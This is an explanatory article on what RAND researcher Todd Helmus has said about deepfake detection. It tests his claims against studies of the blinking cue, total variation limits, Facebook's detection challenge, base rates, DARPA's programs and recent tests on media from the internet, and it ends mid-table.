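# Todd Helmus on deepfake detection technology and its limits

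## What has Todd Helmus said about deepfake detection?

Todd C. Helmus is a senior behavioral scientist at RAND, a nonprofit American policy research organization, where he studies disinformation and violent extremism. He has a doctorate in clinical psychology and, according to the McCain Institute's profile *Dr. Todd Helmus*, has served as a deployed analyst with U.S. military commands in Iraq and Afghanistan. His main work on deepfakes is a primer for policymakers that RAND published in July 2022. It surveys ways to counter fake video and concludes that detection programs were improving but losing to the programs that make the fakes. He repeated that view in a March 2023 interview. His latest known publication on the subject, a paper with a RAND co-author, came out in April 2024.

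### Deepfakes, generators and detectors

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Helmus (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, gives the example of a TikTok account that in 2021 posted clips of what looked like the actor Tom Cruise. A shallow fake misleads through ordinary editing, without AI. In the best-known case, someone slowed down an interview with Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. A detection program that searches for synthetic faces will find none in the Pelosi clip, because the footage is genuine.

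A generator is a model that produces synthetic media, and a detector is a program that classifies a file as real or synthetic based on its content. In the primer, Helmus explains both through the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN is a pair of models that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, which may be a real photograph or the generator's output, and estimates the probability that it is real. Helmus borrows a comparison of the generator to a forger and the discriminator to a detective.

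Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. First the software gives the discriminator a batch of real photographs and a batch of generated images, and adjusts it to score the real ones higher and the generated ones lower. Then it freezes the discriminator and adjusts the generator so that its images would score higher. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. In Goodfellow's formulation, the discriminator is trained to maximize, and the generator to minimize, the average of log D(x) over real images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images G(z), where D is the discriminator's score. In theory, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than score every image one half. Real systems usually stop short of that point and leave traces that a detector can pick up.

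In the primer, Helmus writes that detection programs "seek to build increasingly effective discriminators." That is roughly right, since detectors and discriminators both sort real content from synthetic. But a discriminator only faces the generator it trains with, while a detector on a social media platform has to handle files from generators its developers may never have seen.

The account also dates quickly. By the time the primer appeared, image generation was moving to diffusion models, which produce better and more varied pictures than GANs, as Helmus's later co-author Bilva Chandra explains in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (2024). *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (2023), by Helmus's RAND colleagues Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and others, describes how such a model works. Developers take millions of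 labeled images and add noise to them step by step until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. Given a text prompt, it starts from random pixels and removes noise until the picture fits the words. Anyone can still train a detector on its output, but in its basic form a diffusion model learns without a discriminator, the part of a GAN that tries to spot fakes during training.

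### The 2022 primer

RAND published the primer in a series of short papers on policy questions, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored it. Helmus wrote it to give policymakers, particularly those in national security, an overview of the deepfake threat. He reviewed the published literature and consulted 12 unnamed people whom he calls leading experts in the disinformation field. He did not build or test any detectors, so his statements about their performance are only as reliable as the studies he cites. One of his two reviewers, Christian Johnson, was preparing a RAND report on detection technology at the time, and Helmus relies on him for a central technical claim, that detectors face a mathematical limit.

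The primer covers fake video, cloned voices, fake still images and machine-written text before it narrows to video. Its passage on still images describes how generated faces defeat reverse image search, an older check unrelated to AI that finds other copies of a picture online. Investigators could use it to expose propagandists who put stolen photographs of real people on fake accounts, but a generated face has no original to find. Helmus's example is "Katie Jones," a LinkedIn profile connected to an official in the Trump administration. Experts considered its photograph a deepfake and part of a state-run espionage operation.

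Helmus is fairly restrained about the size of the threat. He writes that deepfake pornography had already harmed many women, but that the political havoc commentators predicted for the 2020 U.S. election did not happen. Good fakes still took a lot of money and work. The Tom Cruise deepfakes required two months of model training, two graphics processors at more than $5,795 each, a frame-by-frame check for flaws and a skilled impersonator.

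Most of the primer's reasons for calm, including most of its optimism about detection, come from Tim Hwang's 2020 study *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Hwang expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make, but judged from the state of detection that defenders could keep them "largely at bay." He saw a greater danger in tailored fakes by technically sophisticated actors. Helmus accepts the obstacles Hwang lists but expects them to be temporary. He expects that anyone will one day be able to make a highly realistic deepfake with a smartphone app, and that growing realism will make detection less likely. The primer's pessimism about detection is his own or comes from other sources.

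Helmus also asks whether people can spot deepfakes unaided, and reports conflicting findings. Nils Köbis and colleagues found in 2021 that realistic deepfakes routinely fooled viewers, who overestimated their own skill, but Matthew Groh and colleagues found that people often did better than machines. Helmus does not try to settle the question and calls for more experiments.

He then surveys five responses. The first is detection by automated systems, and he mentions the U.S. Defense Department's research programs and a public competition that Facebook ran. The second is provenance, a verifiable record attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was edited. Under the scheme he describes, a photographer switches on a secure mode on a smartphone, the software attaches a cryptographic signature to the image, and viewers can later click an icon to see the original and any edits.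 Provenance gives viewers grounds for trusting a genuine picture, but it does not identify fakes. Helmus points out that it also does nothing for a picture whose maker never switched on the secure mode.

The third response is regulation. Texas and California had passed laws against deceptive videos of candidates in the weeks before an election, but Helmus doubts that these laws can reach foreign makers or survive First Amendment challenges. The fourth is open-source investigation and journalism, in which reporters and fact-checkers use free tools such as reverse image search and metadata analysis. The last is media literacy, which teaches audiences to question what they see. The five responses overlap. Some of the free tools he lists for journalists run algorithms that detect image tampering, and he also wants journalists to have high-quality GAN-based detectors.

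Helmus writes that detection had improved significantly over several years, but so had deepfakes, and that the resulting arms race was "decidedly in favor of those creating the deepfake content." His main reasons are that deepfake makers quickly adapt to whatever cues detectors rely on and that better images leave fewer cues to find. Continued investment in detection is still one of his five recommendations.

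Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022) quoted Helmus's verdict in full and asked Matthew Stamm, an engineer at Drexel University who had worked on detecting fake media for about 15 years, for comment. Stamm agreed that outstanding deepfakes were neither easy nor cheap to make, but was unsure how much this mattered, because a cheap fake that confirms what people already believe often has the same effect. Helmus makes much the same point in his discussion of the Pelosi video. In his published comments, Stamm did not dispute Helmus's verdict on who was winning the arms race.

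### Talks, interviews and the 2024 paper

On November 16, 2022, Helmus presented the primer to Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a program that arranges expert briefings for the U.S. defense community. SMA's summary of the talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022), is in the organizers' words. According to the summary, he said that most fakes were shallow fakes, which were cheap to make and easy to identify, whereas a high-quality deepfake cost thousands of dollars and took months. He added that an adversary who planned one at least two months ahead might have a strong effect on an election. The summary lists regulation, media literacy, journalism and provenance as countermeasures. It mentions automated detection only in a closing remark that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had put millions of dollars into identifying and combating deepfakes.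 The talk as summarized adds nothing to the primer's case on detection, but the list of countermeasures is too little evidence to conclude that Helmus had changed his mind, since the organizers wrote it.

Two of Helmus's RAND colleagues, Mondschein and Doss (2022), were blunter that same month. They wrote in *America May Not Be Ready for the Looming Tsunami of Deepfakes* that generators were winning the race against automatic detectors. Helmus was evidently not the only person at RAND who held this view.

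Helmus gave his fullest spoken account in an interview with Sajjan Gohel for NATO DEEP Dive, the podcast of a NATO defense education program. Tokarczyk (2023), in *DEEP Dive Podcast– episode 36 just launched!*, announced the episode on March 31, 2023. It was probably recorded about ten days earlier, since Helmus mentions that fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest had begun to circulate "yesterday," and those pictures spread around March 20 and 21.

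Gohel asked what clues give a fake away, and Helmus's answer depended on the kind of fake. He guessed that the naked eye would struggle with the best face-swap videos, which take months to make. He said an attentive viewer could still easily recognize fully synthetic presenters, such as the news anchors in a recent Chinese campaign on YouTube, by their head movements and tone of voice. He expected generated text and still images to fool many people, and he called image generation "good to go" for propaganda. In the primer, eight months earlier, he had discussed generated images mainly as profile photographs, but by the time he spoke to Gohel, anyone could type a sentence and get a picture of an event that never happened.

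On automated detection, Helmus first said, "I really can't speak to the high-end technology of that." He then explained GANs as two competing computers, one that makes fakes and one that detects them, and concluded that detection is often built into the making of the fake. This conclusion goes further than the primer. It is true of GANs but not of basic diffusion models, which by then were behind many of the text-to-image tools he had just described.

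He also doubted that detectors were still as good as they had been in Facebook's competition, whose results came out in 2020. The best of them had caught about 65 percent of the fake videos, he told Gohel, and "you might not even be that successful now." He offered little support for this doubt, introducing it with "I've heard" and naming no study. He also described the 65 percent as a detection rate, the share of fakes that a detector catches, whereas in the primer he had called it an accuracy, the share of all files, real and fake, that a detector labels correctly. The two measures can differ widely. A program that calls every file fake has a detection rate of 100 percent, but if half the files are real, its accuracy is 50 percent.

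The rest of the answer follows the primer closely. Helmus said that once defenders use a detector, it is "outed" and deepfake makers can design around it. His example was again early deepfakes whose subjects did not blink properly, a flaw that makers fixed within about a month. He dated the discovery of this flaw to 2019, but the study he cites in the primer is from June 2018. He ended by calling the battlefield "definitely in favour" of those who create content. His conclusion had thus become slightly firmer between July 2022 and March 2023, with no new measurements to support the change.

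Marcellino and colleagues, who drafted their paper in the same months, were more careful. They thought it was too early to say anything definitive about the gap between generation and detection, and wrote that detection "is at a disadvantage at the moment." They also expected the technical problem to get worse as generators matured.

Two other podcast episodes, both undated, add little specific information. The host of The Social Chemist describes the conversation with Helmus as covering AI-generated imagery, the prospects of regulating it and its effect on research into fake news, but does not mention detection. The other episode, from Open Minds, has detection in its title, but Balkaran introduces it in *Deepfakes* with general remarks on the harm that deepfakes can do in politics and pornography, and reports no claim by Helmus about how well detectors work.

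The April 2024 paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses* (Helmus and Chandra, 2024), has a different purpose from the primer. Helmus and Chandra aimed to briefly review for policymakers and scholars how generative AI might damage a trustworthy information environment. They worked from published material, and they write that they avoid recommending specific policies and instead try to summarize the strengths and limitations of the major proposals. (The abstract in RAND's catalogue entry sounds more ambitious, with its mention of "tangible and detailed" solutions.) Neither the abstract nor the introduction contains a verdict on detection like the one from 2022. The 2024 list of abbreviations also omits GAN, which was in the primer's list, and adds "large language model."

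Helmus has made no known public statements on detection in 2025 or 2026, so his clearest judgment of how detectors perform remains the one he gave Gohel in March 2023. The only test result supporting it dates from 2020.

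## Why does Helmus think the makers of deepfakes have the advantage?

Helmus has few measurements to support his conclusion, so he relies mainly on argument. He reasons that deepfake makers soon fix any flaw that researchers publish, that the process of making a deepfake often includes a detector, and that there are mathematical limits on how well any detector can perform. He also cites Hwang's point that an adversary can keep a new generator hidden until the moment it matters most.

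### Published flaws and the blinking case

Helmus gives one example of makers fixing a published flaw. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) reported in *In Ictu Oculi* that people in videos made with DeepFake, a face-swapping program released earlier that year, hardly blinked. They traced this to the program's training photographs. They estimated that at an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, about 7.5 percent of photographs of a person would catch a blink. Few of those end up online, so the program had few examples of closed eyes to learn from.

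Their program finds the face in each frame, lines it up, cuts out the eyes and passes them to a neural network that classifies them as open or closed. The network also uses earlier frames, since an eye that has just reopened will probably stay open for a while. It scored 0.99 at telling open eyes from closed ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. That score doesn't measure how well the program tells fake videos from real ones.

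The evidence for fake and real videos is thinner. In the conference version of the paper, also titled *In Ictu Oculi*, Li, Chang and Lyu ran the program on 49 clips of interviews and presentations, each about ten seconds long, and on 49 fakes they had made with DeepFake. They counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the real clips and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below ten blinks a minute, the rate they took as normal for humans, but they did not report how many real clips did too. Anyone who blinks fewer than twice in a ten-second clip falls below that rate. The 2018 preprint cites a rate of 4.5 blinks a minute for people reading (it prints "blinks/second," evidently a slip) and adds that many filmed politicians probably are reading. A real clip of a politician with a script could easily have failed the test.

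Helmus wrote in the primer that the fakes changed "within a matter of weeks", which agrees with the 30 days or so he mentioned to Gohel. The claim seems to go back to an anecdote. According to Brandknew's *These New Tricks Can Outsmart Deepfake Videos*, a repost of an October 2018 Wired article, Lyu's team received anonymous emails a few weeks after putting the draft online, with links to YouTube fakes whose subjects opened and closed their eyes more normally. The article does not mention how many videos there were or how often the people in them blinked, so it cannot support Helmus's statement to NATO DEEP Dive that "all the deepfakes" then started blinking believably. Still, Lyu confirmed the general point in The Conversation in June 2019, when he wrote that the latest generation of deepfakes had adapted.

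It is less certain that the makers learned from the paper. *Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido and colleagues, 2018) came out at the end of May 2018, shortly before the blinking preprint, and described a generator that copied a source actor's head movements, expression, gaze and blinking onto another person. At least one research system could therefore produce blinking before anyone had published the lack of it as a sign of a deepfake. The flaw was also easy to fix, since makers could, as Lyu himself pointed out, add photographs with closed eyes or train on video.

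A more recent case suggests that a cue can disappear even if nobody tries to remove it. A beating heart causes slight changes in skin color, and some detectors look for this pulse on the assumption that a fake face will lack it. BBC Science Focus reports that when Peter Eisert's team tested such a detector on the latest deepfakes, the detector often found a realistic heartbeat that no one had deliberately added. The pulse had carried over from the real video used to make the fake. Eisert said that a detector that worked nicely two years ago "begins to completely fail today." This supports Helmus's conclusion but not quite his reason for it, since the makers in this case didn't need to learn anything from the detector.

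Other evidence supports Helmus's view. Lyu (2019) told Congress in *Online Imposters and Disinformation* that attackers seemed to have the advantage because they could adjust their algorithm whenever a new detection method became public. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in March 2024 that deepfake creators were finding sophisticated ways to evade detection.

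However, blinking was an unusually simple cue, easy for any maker to understand and fix. Lyu's testimony also describes detectors that look for traces left by warping a synthetic face to fit a moving head, and others that use neural networks trained on examples without a cue named in advance. Lyu expected a combination of methods to work best. According to Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, still examines shadows, reflections and the physics of a scene, although newer fakes increasingly test this approach too. To get past several such checks, a maker has to fix several unrelated faults at once. Lyu told Wired that his aim was to make fakery "more difficult, more time-consuming," which a detector can do even if makers eventually get around it.

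### The detector inside a GAN

Helmus's second reason, from the 2023 interview, is that the process of creating a deepfake often includes detection. If a GAN's discriminator were as good as any detector a platform might use, images that fooled the discriminator would also fool the platform's detector.

But the discriminator is trained only against its own generator, so it is a weak stand-in for a platform's detector. Engineers building a platform's detector start after the generator is finished. They can collect thousands of its images, train a larger model on them, and use features that the discriminator never examined. The generator hasn't been adjusted to evade this new detector. In this respect the defenders have the advantage, at least until the makers get hold of the detector.

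The blinking case shows how a GAN's built-in detector differs from an outside one. Li and colleagues describe DeepFake as a GAN trained on a large number of still face images. A discriminator that judges stills would not flag open eyes, because they are normal in photographs. The lack of blinking only shows over several seconds of video. Training against the built-in detector had left this flaw in place, and an outside detector that checked for blinking found it.

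Not all deepfakes were made with GANs, even when Helmus's favorite examples were new. Lyu testified in 2019 that the fake prepared for that hearing came from a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. He advised Congress to regulate the act of faking rather than any single tool.

The move to diffusion models weakens the argument further. Training a diffusion model reduces the average squared difference between the noise added to a picture and the model's estimate of that noise. That quantity doesn't measure whether a detector could recognize the output, though some developers add a discriminator at one stage of a diffusion system.

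Two reasons for the makers' advantage apply even when the generator is not a GAN. First, someone with access to a detector can use its verdicts as feedback, in place of the opponent built into a GAN. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) warns that this kind of adversary may compromise a single detector or even a whole approach that combines many detection models. Helmus's remark that a detector is "outed" once defenders use it fits here, and unlike his point about GANs, it does not depend on how the generator works. Second, a diffusion model, like a GAN, learns to imitate real pictures, and the better it does so, the fewer differences remain for anyone to find. This happens even if makers are not thinking about detectors. Chandra writes in her 2024 paper on generated images that detection has to keep improving because adversaries and the technology both improve.

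### The mathematical limit

Helmus considers his third reason more significant than the blinking case. He quotes his RAND colleague Christian Johnson, who wrote that there is a "fundamental mathematical limit" to how well a given detector can distinguish real images from synthetic ones. Helmus adds that as GANs produce higher-resolution images, even high-quality detectors will be unable to tell those images from real ones.

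There is such a limit, and a short calculation gives its size. Let P be the distribution of real files, meaning the probability that a real file has any particular content, and let Q be the distribution of fakes. Suppose that half the files are real and half are fake. Any detector amounts to a set A of files that it labels fake. It catches a share Q(A) of the fakes and wrongly flags a share P(A) of the real files, so its accuracy is

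½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A)).

The best detector flags exactly the files that are more likely under Q than under P, which makes the difference Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible. Statisticians call that largest difference the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2. With a TV of 0.3 it is 65 percent, and with a TV of 0.05 it is 52.5 percent, barely better than tossing a coin. More computing power or a better design cannot raise these figures, because the remaining errors come from files that both real cameras and generators could have produced.

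For the limit on detection, Helmus cites *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (Agarwal and Varshney, 2019). Agarwal and Varshney, two engineers at the University of Illinois, treat detection as a test of two hypotheses: an image's pixels come from the distribution of real images, or from the distribution that a GAN produces. They describe a GAN by its oracle error, the smallest distance from real images that its design allows. A better GAN has a smaller oracle error and is harder to detect, so to this extent the paper supports Helmus.

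On resolution, however, it points the other way. Agarwal and Varshney calculate an upper bound on the error of the best detector, which guarantees that the detector does at least that well. If an image consists of n pixels and TV is now the distance between real and fake for a single pixel, the bound on the error is

(1 − TV²)^(n/2).

The bound shrinks quickly as n grows. Agarwal and Varshney conclude that if people insisted on very high resolution before trusting an image, only an extremely accurate GAN could escape detection. A larger image gives the detector more evidence. Taken literally, Helmus's statement is the opposite of what his source found. He may have used "resolution" to mean realism, in which case the statement is reasonable.

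The same formula shows how a detector can gain by pooling evidence from many frames of a video. Suppose the TV for one frame is 0.3, so the best possible accuracy on that frame alone is 65 percent. With 100 independent frames, the bound on the error is 0.91 to the power of 50, which is just under 1 percent. With a TV of 0.05, a detector would need about 3,700 independent frames to bring the bound down to 1 percent. Real frames are not independent, because each looks almost like the one before. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second therefore provides much less evidence than 300 independent frames would. But a sequence can also contain evidence that no single frame does, such as missing blinks. The limit for a whole clip depends on how much real and fake clips differ as wholes, which is never less than how much their single frames differ.

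Agarwal and Varshney's result relies on strong assumptions. They treat the pixels of an image as independent draws from one distribution, which they admit makes the test easier than it is with real pictures, where neighboring pixels resemble each other. They also assume that both distributions are fully known, whereas a real detector has to learn from examples. Their framework covers images that a GAN generates from random numbers, and they leave face swaps, the kind of deepfake in most of Helmus's video examples, to future work. The basic limit of (1 + TV)/2 doesn't depend on any of these assumptions and applies equally to diffusion models.

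But neither the limit nor the paper shows that present generators are close to it. Someone would have to measure the TV between real and synthetic video to know that, and Agarwal and Varshney did not try to. Testing a detector can only establish a minimum for the TV. If a detector reaches 80 percent accuracy on equal numbers of real and fake files, the TV must be at least 0.6, since no detector can beat the limit. If it reaches only 55 percent, the fakes may be nearly perfect or the detector may be poor.

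Helmus overlooks this when he writes that, because of the limit, the 65 percent accuracy in Facebook's competition was "not surprising." That figure happens to match a TV of 0.3, but it measures what particular programs achieved on unfamiliar videos, so it does not show that a better program would have failed too. The difference matters for his recommendations, because more money for detection would be wasted if the fakes had already reached the limit but can help if detectors have merely not learned what to look for.

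Readers cannot check how Johnson reached his conclusion because his report, *Deepfakes and Detection Technologies*, has no known published version as of late 2026. Helmus cited it as forthcoming in 2022. Agarwal and Varshney's preprint is therefore the only available source for the claim.

The limit also applies only to detectors that judge a file by its content. A viewer who knows that a politician was in another city that day has evidence that is not in the video. Mondschein and Doss write that in RAND's research, people might have been better at telling deepfakes from authentic videos if they understood the social context.

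### Held-back generators

In software security, a zero day is a flaw that the developers do not yet know about, so attackers can exploit it before a repair exists. Hwang applied the term to deepfakes. Since detectors learn from known fakes, an adversary with a custom generator has good reason to hold it back until a key moment, such as the week before an election. Defenders would have no samples from it until it was first used. Once they had samples, the adversary's advantage would begin to fade.

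Helmus's primer lists this among the factors that limit deepfakes, since an adversary who saves a generator for one occasion will not flood the internet with its output. But it also strongly supports his view that makers have the advantage, arguably more than the mathematical limit does. The limit assumes a detector with exact information about what the fakes look like. Against a generator that no outsider has seen, a detector may fall far short of that limit, even if the fakes contain plenty of flaws. A fake released just before a vote also has to go undetected for only a few days.

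How much an adversary gains by waiting depends on whether detectors generalize to fakes from generators that were not in their training data. A detector tends to rely on whatever trace best separates the fakes it has seen from real files. If a new generator does not leave that trace, the detector may miss its output completely. Researchers were still working on this problem in July 2026, when *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* cited a series of attempts to build "generalizable" or "universal" detectors. It also cited work on continual detection, in which a detector keeps learning as new kinds of fakes appear. This much work suggests that the problem is unsolved, but it does not show how far detectors fall short.

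Hwang did not think the zero day would let makers beat detection in every case. He was confident that detection can contain commodity fakes, which people make with widely available tools. That confidence makes sense, because the people who build detectors can use the same tools to produce as many training samples as they like. He worried more about custom fakes by skilled actors, since even moderately resourced campaigns, he wrote, could get what they needed to build a generator. But he thought the need to avoid attribution, the time it takes to train a model and the supply of data would limit the use of custom fakes.

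A fake can be contained without perfect detection. Agarwal and Varshney illustrate this with a model from epidemiology, in which a fake spreads through a network like a disease and a person who recognizes it recovers. The fake stays local if the chance of passing it on, divided by the chance of detecting it, is below a threshold that depends on the network. If the chance of passing it on is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.4, detecting the fake just over half the time is enough. The model is very simple and they did not test it on real data, but it shows that Hwang could be right about commodity fakes even if Helmus is right that detectors miss many of them.

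Hwang's distinction therefore qualifies Helmus's verdict, which covers all deepfakes. The makers' advantage is clearest when skilled people use a new generator and weakest when the tool is old and defenders have studied it. Since 2020, though, the difference between these cases has become less clear. In January 2026, Lyu wrote that he expected generators to synthesize whole participants in a video call in real time, according to an article from the University at Buffalo (2026), where he now works. He concluded that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate" and put his hopes in provenance and in forensic tools that combine several kinds of evidence.

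Hwang's optimism also depends on defenders acting quickly. They can contain a commodity fake only if they collect samples and update their detectors before the tool that made it spreads widely. A company that replaces its public model several times a year may unintentionally leave them without samples at each release.

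## How well do detectors work outside the laboratory?

Helmus supports his verdict with only one test result, from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook opened in December 2019 with $1 million in prizes. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. Researchers have since tested detectors under conditions closer to those a newsroom or a platform faces.

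### Facebook's competition

According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), Facebook built the data by filming 3,426 paid actors in ordinary rooms and outdoors, then swapping faces among 960 of them. Entrants received 119,154 ten-second training clips, of which 100,000 were fake. All the fakes were face swaps, so the results don't show how well detectors work on video that a model generates from scratch.

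During the competition, a public leaderboard showed how each model did on 4,000 clips, half of them fake. The people in these clips did not appear in the training data, and some of the fakes were made with a method not used in that data. Facebook then chose the winners by their results on a hidden set of 10,000 clips, also half fake. Half of these clips came from the actors' footage and half from the internet. Facebook also blurred, rotated or otherwise altered many clips, and the hidden set included alterations that entrants had not met before. A filter that drew a flower crown across the forehead confused the detectors more than any other overlay, including a dog mask that covered the nose and mouth.

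The top model on the public set reached an accuracy of 82.56 percent, and the top model on the hidden set reached 65.18 percent. Helmus cites both figures, rounded, as what "detectors" achieved on the two sets, but they belong to different models. Selim Seferbekov's model, which won on the hidden set, had ranked fourth on the public one, and the next four had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. Meta did not publish the accuracy of Seferbekov's model on the public clips or of the public leader on the hidden ones. The gap of 17 points suggests that unfamiliar clips were harder, but it does not measure how much any one model's accuracy fell.

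Helmus also describes the hidden set as "real-world examples," which is true of only half of it. Seferbekov's winning model did far better on the actors' clips than on those from the internet. Dolhansky and colleagues report each model's log loss, a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct answer, averaged over all clips. Lower is better, and a program that always answers "50 percent" scores 0.69. The winning model scored 0.20 on the actors' clips and 0.66 on the internet clips. About 40 percent of all submissions did worse over the whole hidden set than a program that always answers "50 percent."

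These penalties limit how accurate the winner could have been on internet clips. If a model calls a clip fake whenever it gives that answer a probability above 50 percent, each wrong label carries a penalty of at least 0.69. An average penalty of 0.198 on the actors' clips then means that at most 29 percent of those labels were wrong and at least 71 percent were right. The model averaged 65 percent over two equal halves, so it labeled at most about 59 percent of the internet clips correctly. The internet clips are the closest to the videos that concern Helmus, and on these the best detector of 2020 was probably even weaker than he thought.

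The best models did better than chance on the internet clips, reaching an AUC of 0.734. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. A detector like this is too inaccurate to determine whether a video is fake, but it can help someone choose which videos to check first.

### Accuracy, detection rate and base rate

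Because half of the hidden clips were fake, a coin toss would have scored about 50 percent. A detector with 65 percent accuracy could have caught as few as 30 percent of the fakes, if it never flagged a real clip, or all of them, if it also flagged 70 percent of the real clips.

Facebook had therefore not reported the 65 percent detection rate that Helmus gave NATO DEEP Dive. Meta's wording may have contributed to the error, because it wrote in its post that no participant reached 70 percent accuracy "on unseen deepfakes," although half of the clips were real.

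Neither number shows how well a detector would work on a social media platform, where almost everything is real. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and uses a detector that is right 65 percent of the time on both real and fake videos. The detector catches 65 fakes and wrongly flags 34,965 real videos, so only about one in 540 flagged videos is fake. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time catches 99 fakes and wrongly flags 999 real videos, so about 9 percent of the flagged videos are fake. Even with 99.9 percent accuracy, half of the flagged videos are real.

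In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the share of real files that the detector wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f).

When the share of videos that are fake (b) is tiny, the false alarm rate (f) dominates the result. Dolhansky and colleagues make the same point and suggest that fakes may be rarer than one in a million videos. At one in a million, the 99 percent detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every fake it caught. To roughly imitate real traffic, the researchers recalculated the entrants' results with each false alarm counted 100 times, and the share of alarms that were correct dropped steeply.

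False alarms are less of a problem when someone has already picked out the suspicious files. If a fact-checker receives 100 doubtful clips and half are fake, 99 percent of the better detector's alarms are correct. Helmus wants high-quality detectors for journalists, and a detector of moderate quality is most useful in this setting. A platform that scans every upload needs a far lower rate of false alarms.

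### DARPA's two programs

Helmus's other evidence on detection is the funding of two programs, Media Forensics (MediFor) and Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. DARPA started MediFor in 2016 based on a judgment much like his. According to DARPA's *Media Forensics*, the field "currently favors the manipulator."

MediFor's researchers looked for inconsistencies within the pixels, with the laws of physics, and with other information about the scene. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, program manager Matt Turek explains that each tool gave a file an integrity score and that other software combined these scores into one. Analysts could then start with the files that scored lowest. Turek compared the tools to spam filters and said they would not solve the whole problem. Ranking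 files this way handles the base-rate problem better than giving a verdict on each one, because people examine only the lowest-scoring files.

The program also produced models of how particular public figures, such as the president, move their heads and faces. Software can compare a suspicious video with these models. In principle, defenders can build them from genuine footage, without samples from the generator, which would help against the held-back generators that worried Hwang. The method protects only people whom the defenders have modeled in advance.

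MediFor received $17.5 million in fiscal 2019 and $5.3 million in fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020). The program ended in fiscal 2021. SemaFor began in 2020, and Helmus lists its funding as $19.7 million for fiscal 2021, with $23.4 million requested for fiscal 2022. Both figures match his source, the Congressional Research Service's 2021 report of the same title. This funding is evidence that the government took detection seriously, but it doesn't tell us whether the tools worked.

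The SemaFor program had three aims, according to DARPA's *Semantic Forensics*: detection (finding out whether a file has been generated or manipulated), attribution (inferring whether it comes from a particular organization or person) and characterization (judging whether someone made it for a malicious purpose). The program's name refers to errors of meaning, such as a generated portrait with two different earrings. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* quotes a DARPA budget document that described such errors as "an opportunity for asymmetric advantage" for defenders. A forger has to get every detail right because a detector needs to find only one mistake. This is nearly the reverse of Helmus's argument, though it depends on generators continuing to make mistakes that software can recognize.

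In March 2024, DARPA (2024) announced a public catalog of SemaFor's open-source tools and AI FORCE, a contest for detecting AI-generated images. Notebookcheck reported nearly two dozen released tools. SemaFor ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering Deepfake Defenses* (2025) reports that the agency was passing its tools to other parts of the government and working with companies to sell them, while the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, took over the contest. The announcement gives no error rates. DARPA also hired Aptima, which had led SemaFor's testing, to find markets for the tools and adapt them for civilian use.

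The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets measurement standards, ran yearly tests for MediFor from 2016 to 2020. It now continues that line of work with its own evaluation program for forensic use, which Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024) present in a set of slides, *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*. The slides do not mention SemaFor or its tools, but Lyu's and Stamm's teams took part in the program. In one study, NIST tested two image detectors trained on older generators on images from newer ones. The first struggled, while the second "performs effectively." Two detectors are a small sample, but the result shows that new generators do not always defeat older detectors.

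### Deepfakes from the internet

The broadest public test so far is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It combines posts that X users had flagged with media submitted to TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that let journalists, and later anyone, send in suspicious files for checking. (Nuria Chandra, the first author, is not Helmus's co-author Bilva Chandra.) The set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. People tended to submit what they could not judge themselves, so both the fakes and the real files are probably harder to classify than those in an ordinary feed.

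Free, open-source detectors failed almost completely. The nine main ones had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data their developers had used, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new set. Chandra and colleagues report average declines of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, though their table of individual scores implies about 41 percent for video. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that drops 50 percent from a perfect score does no better than guessing.

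NIST's *GenAI*, the page for the agency's 2026 deepfake project, mentions a decline of 45 to 50 percent when detectors move from academic evaluation "to operational deployment." The range matches the declines that Chandra and colleagues measured, but those were for free research models. Commercial products, which are closer to what organizations actually deploy, did much better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 of them in the versions available in December 2024, without showing the vendors the data. The best product for each kind of media had these results:

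| Media | Accuracy | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
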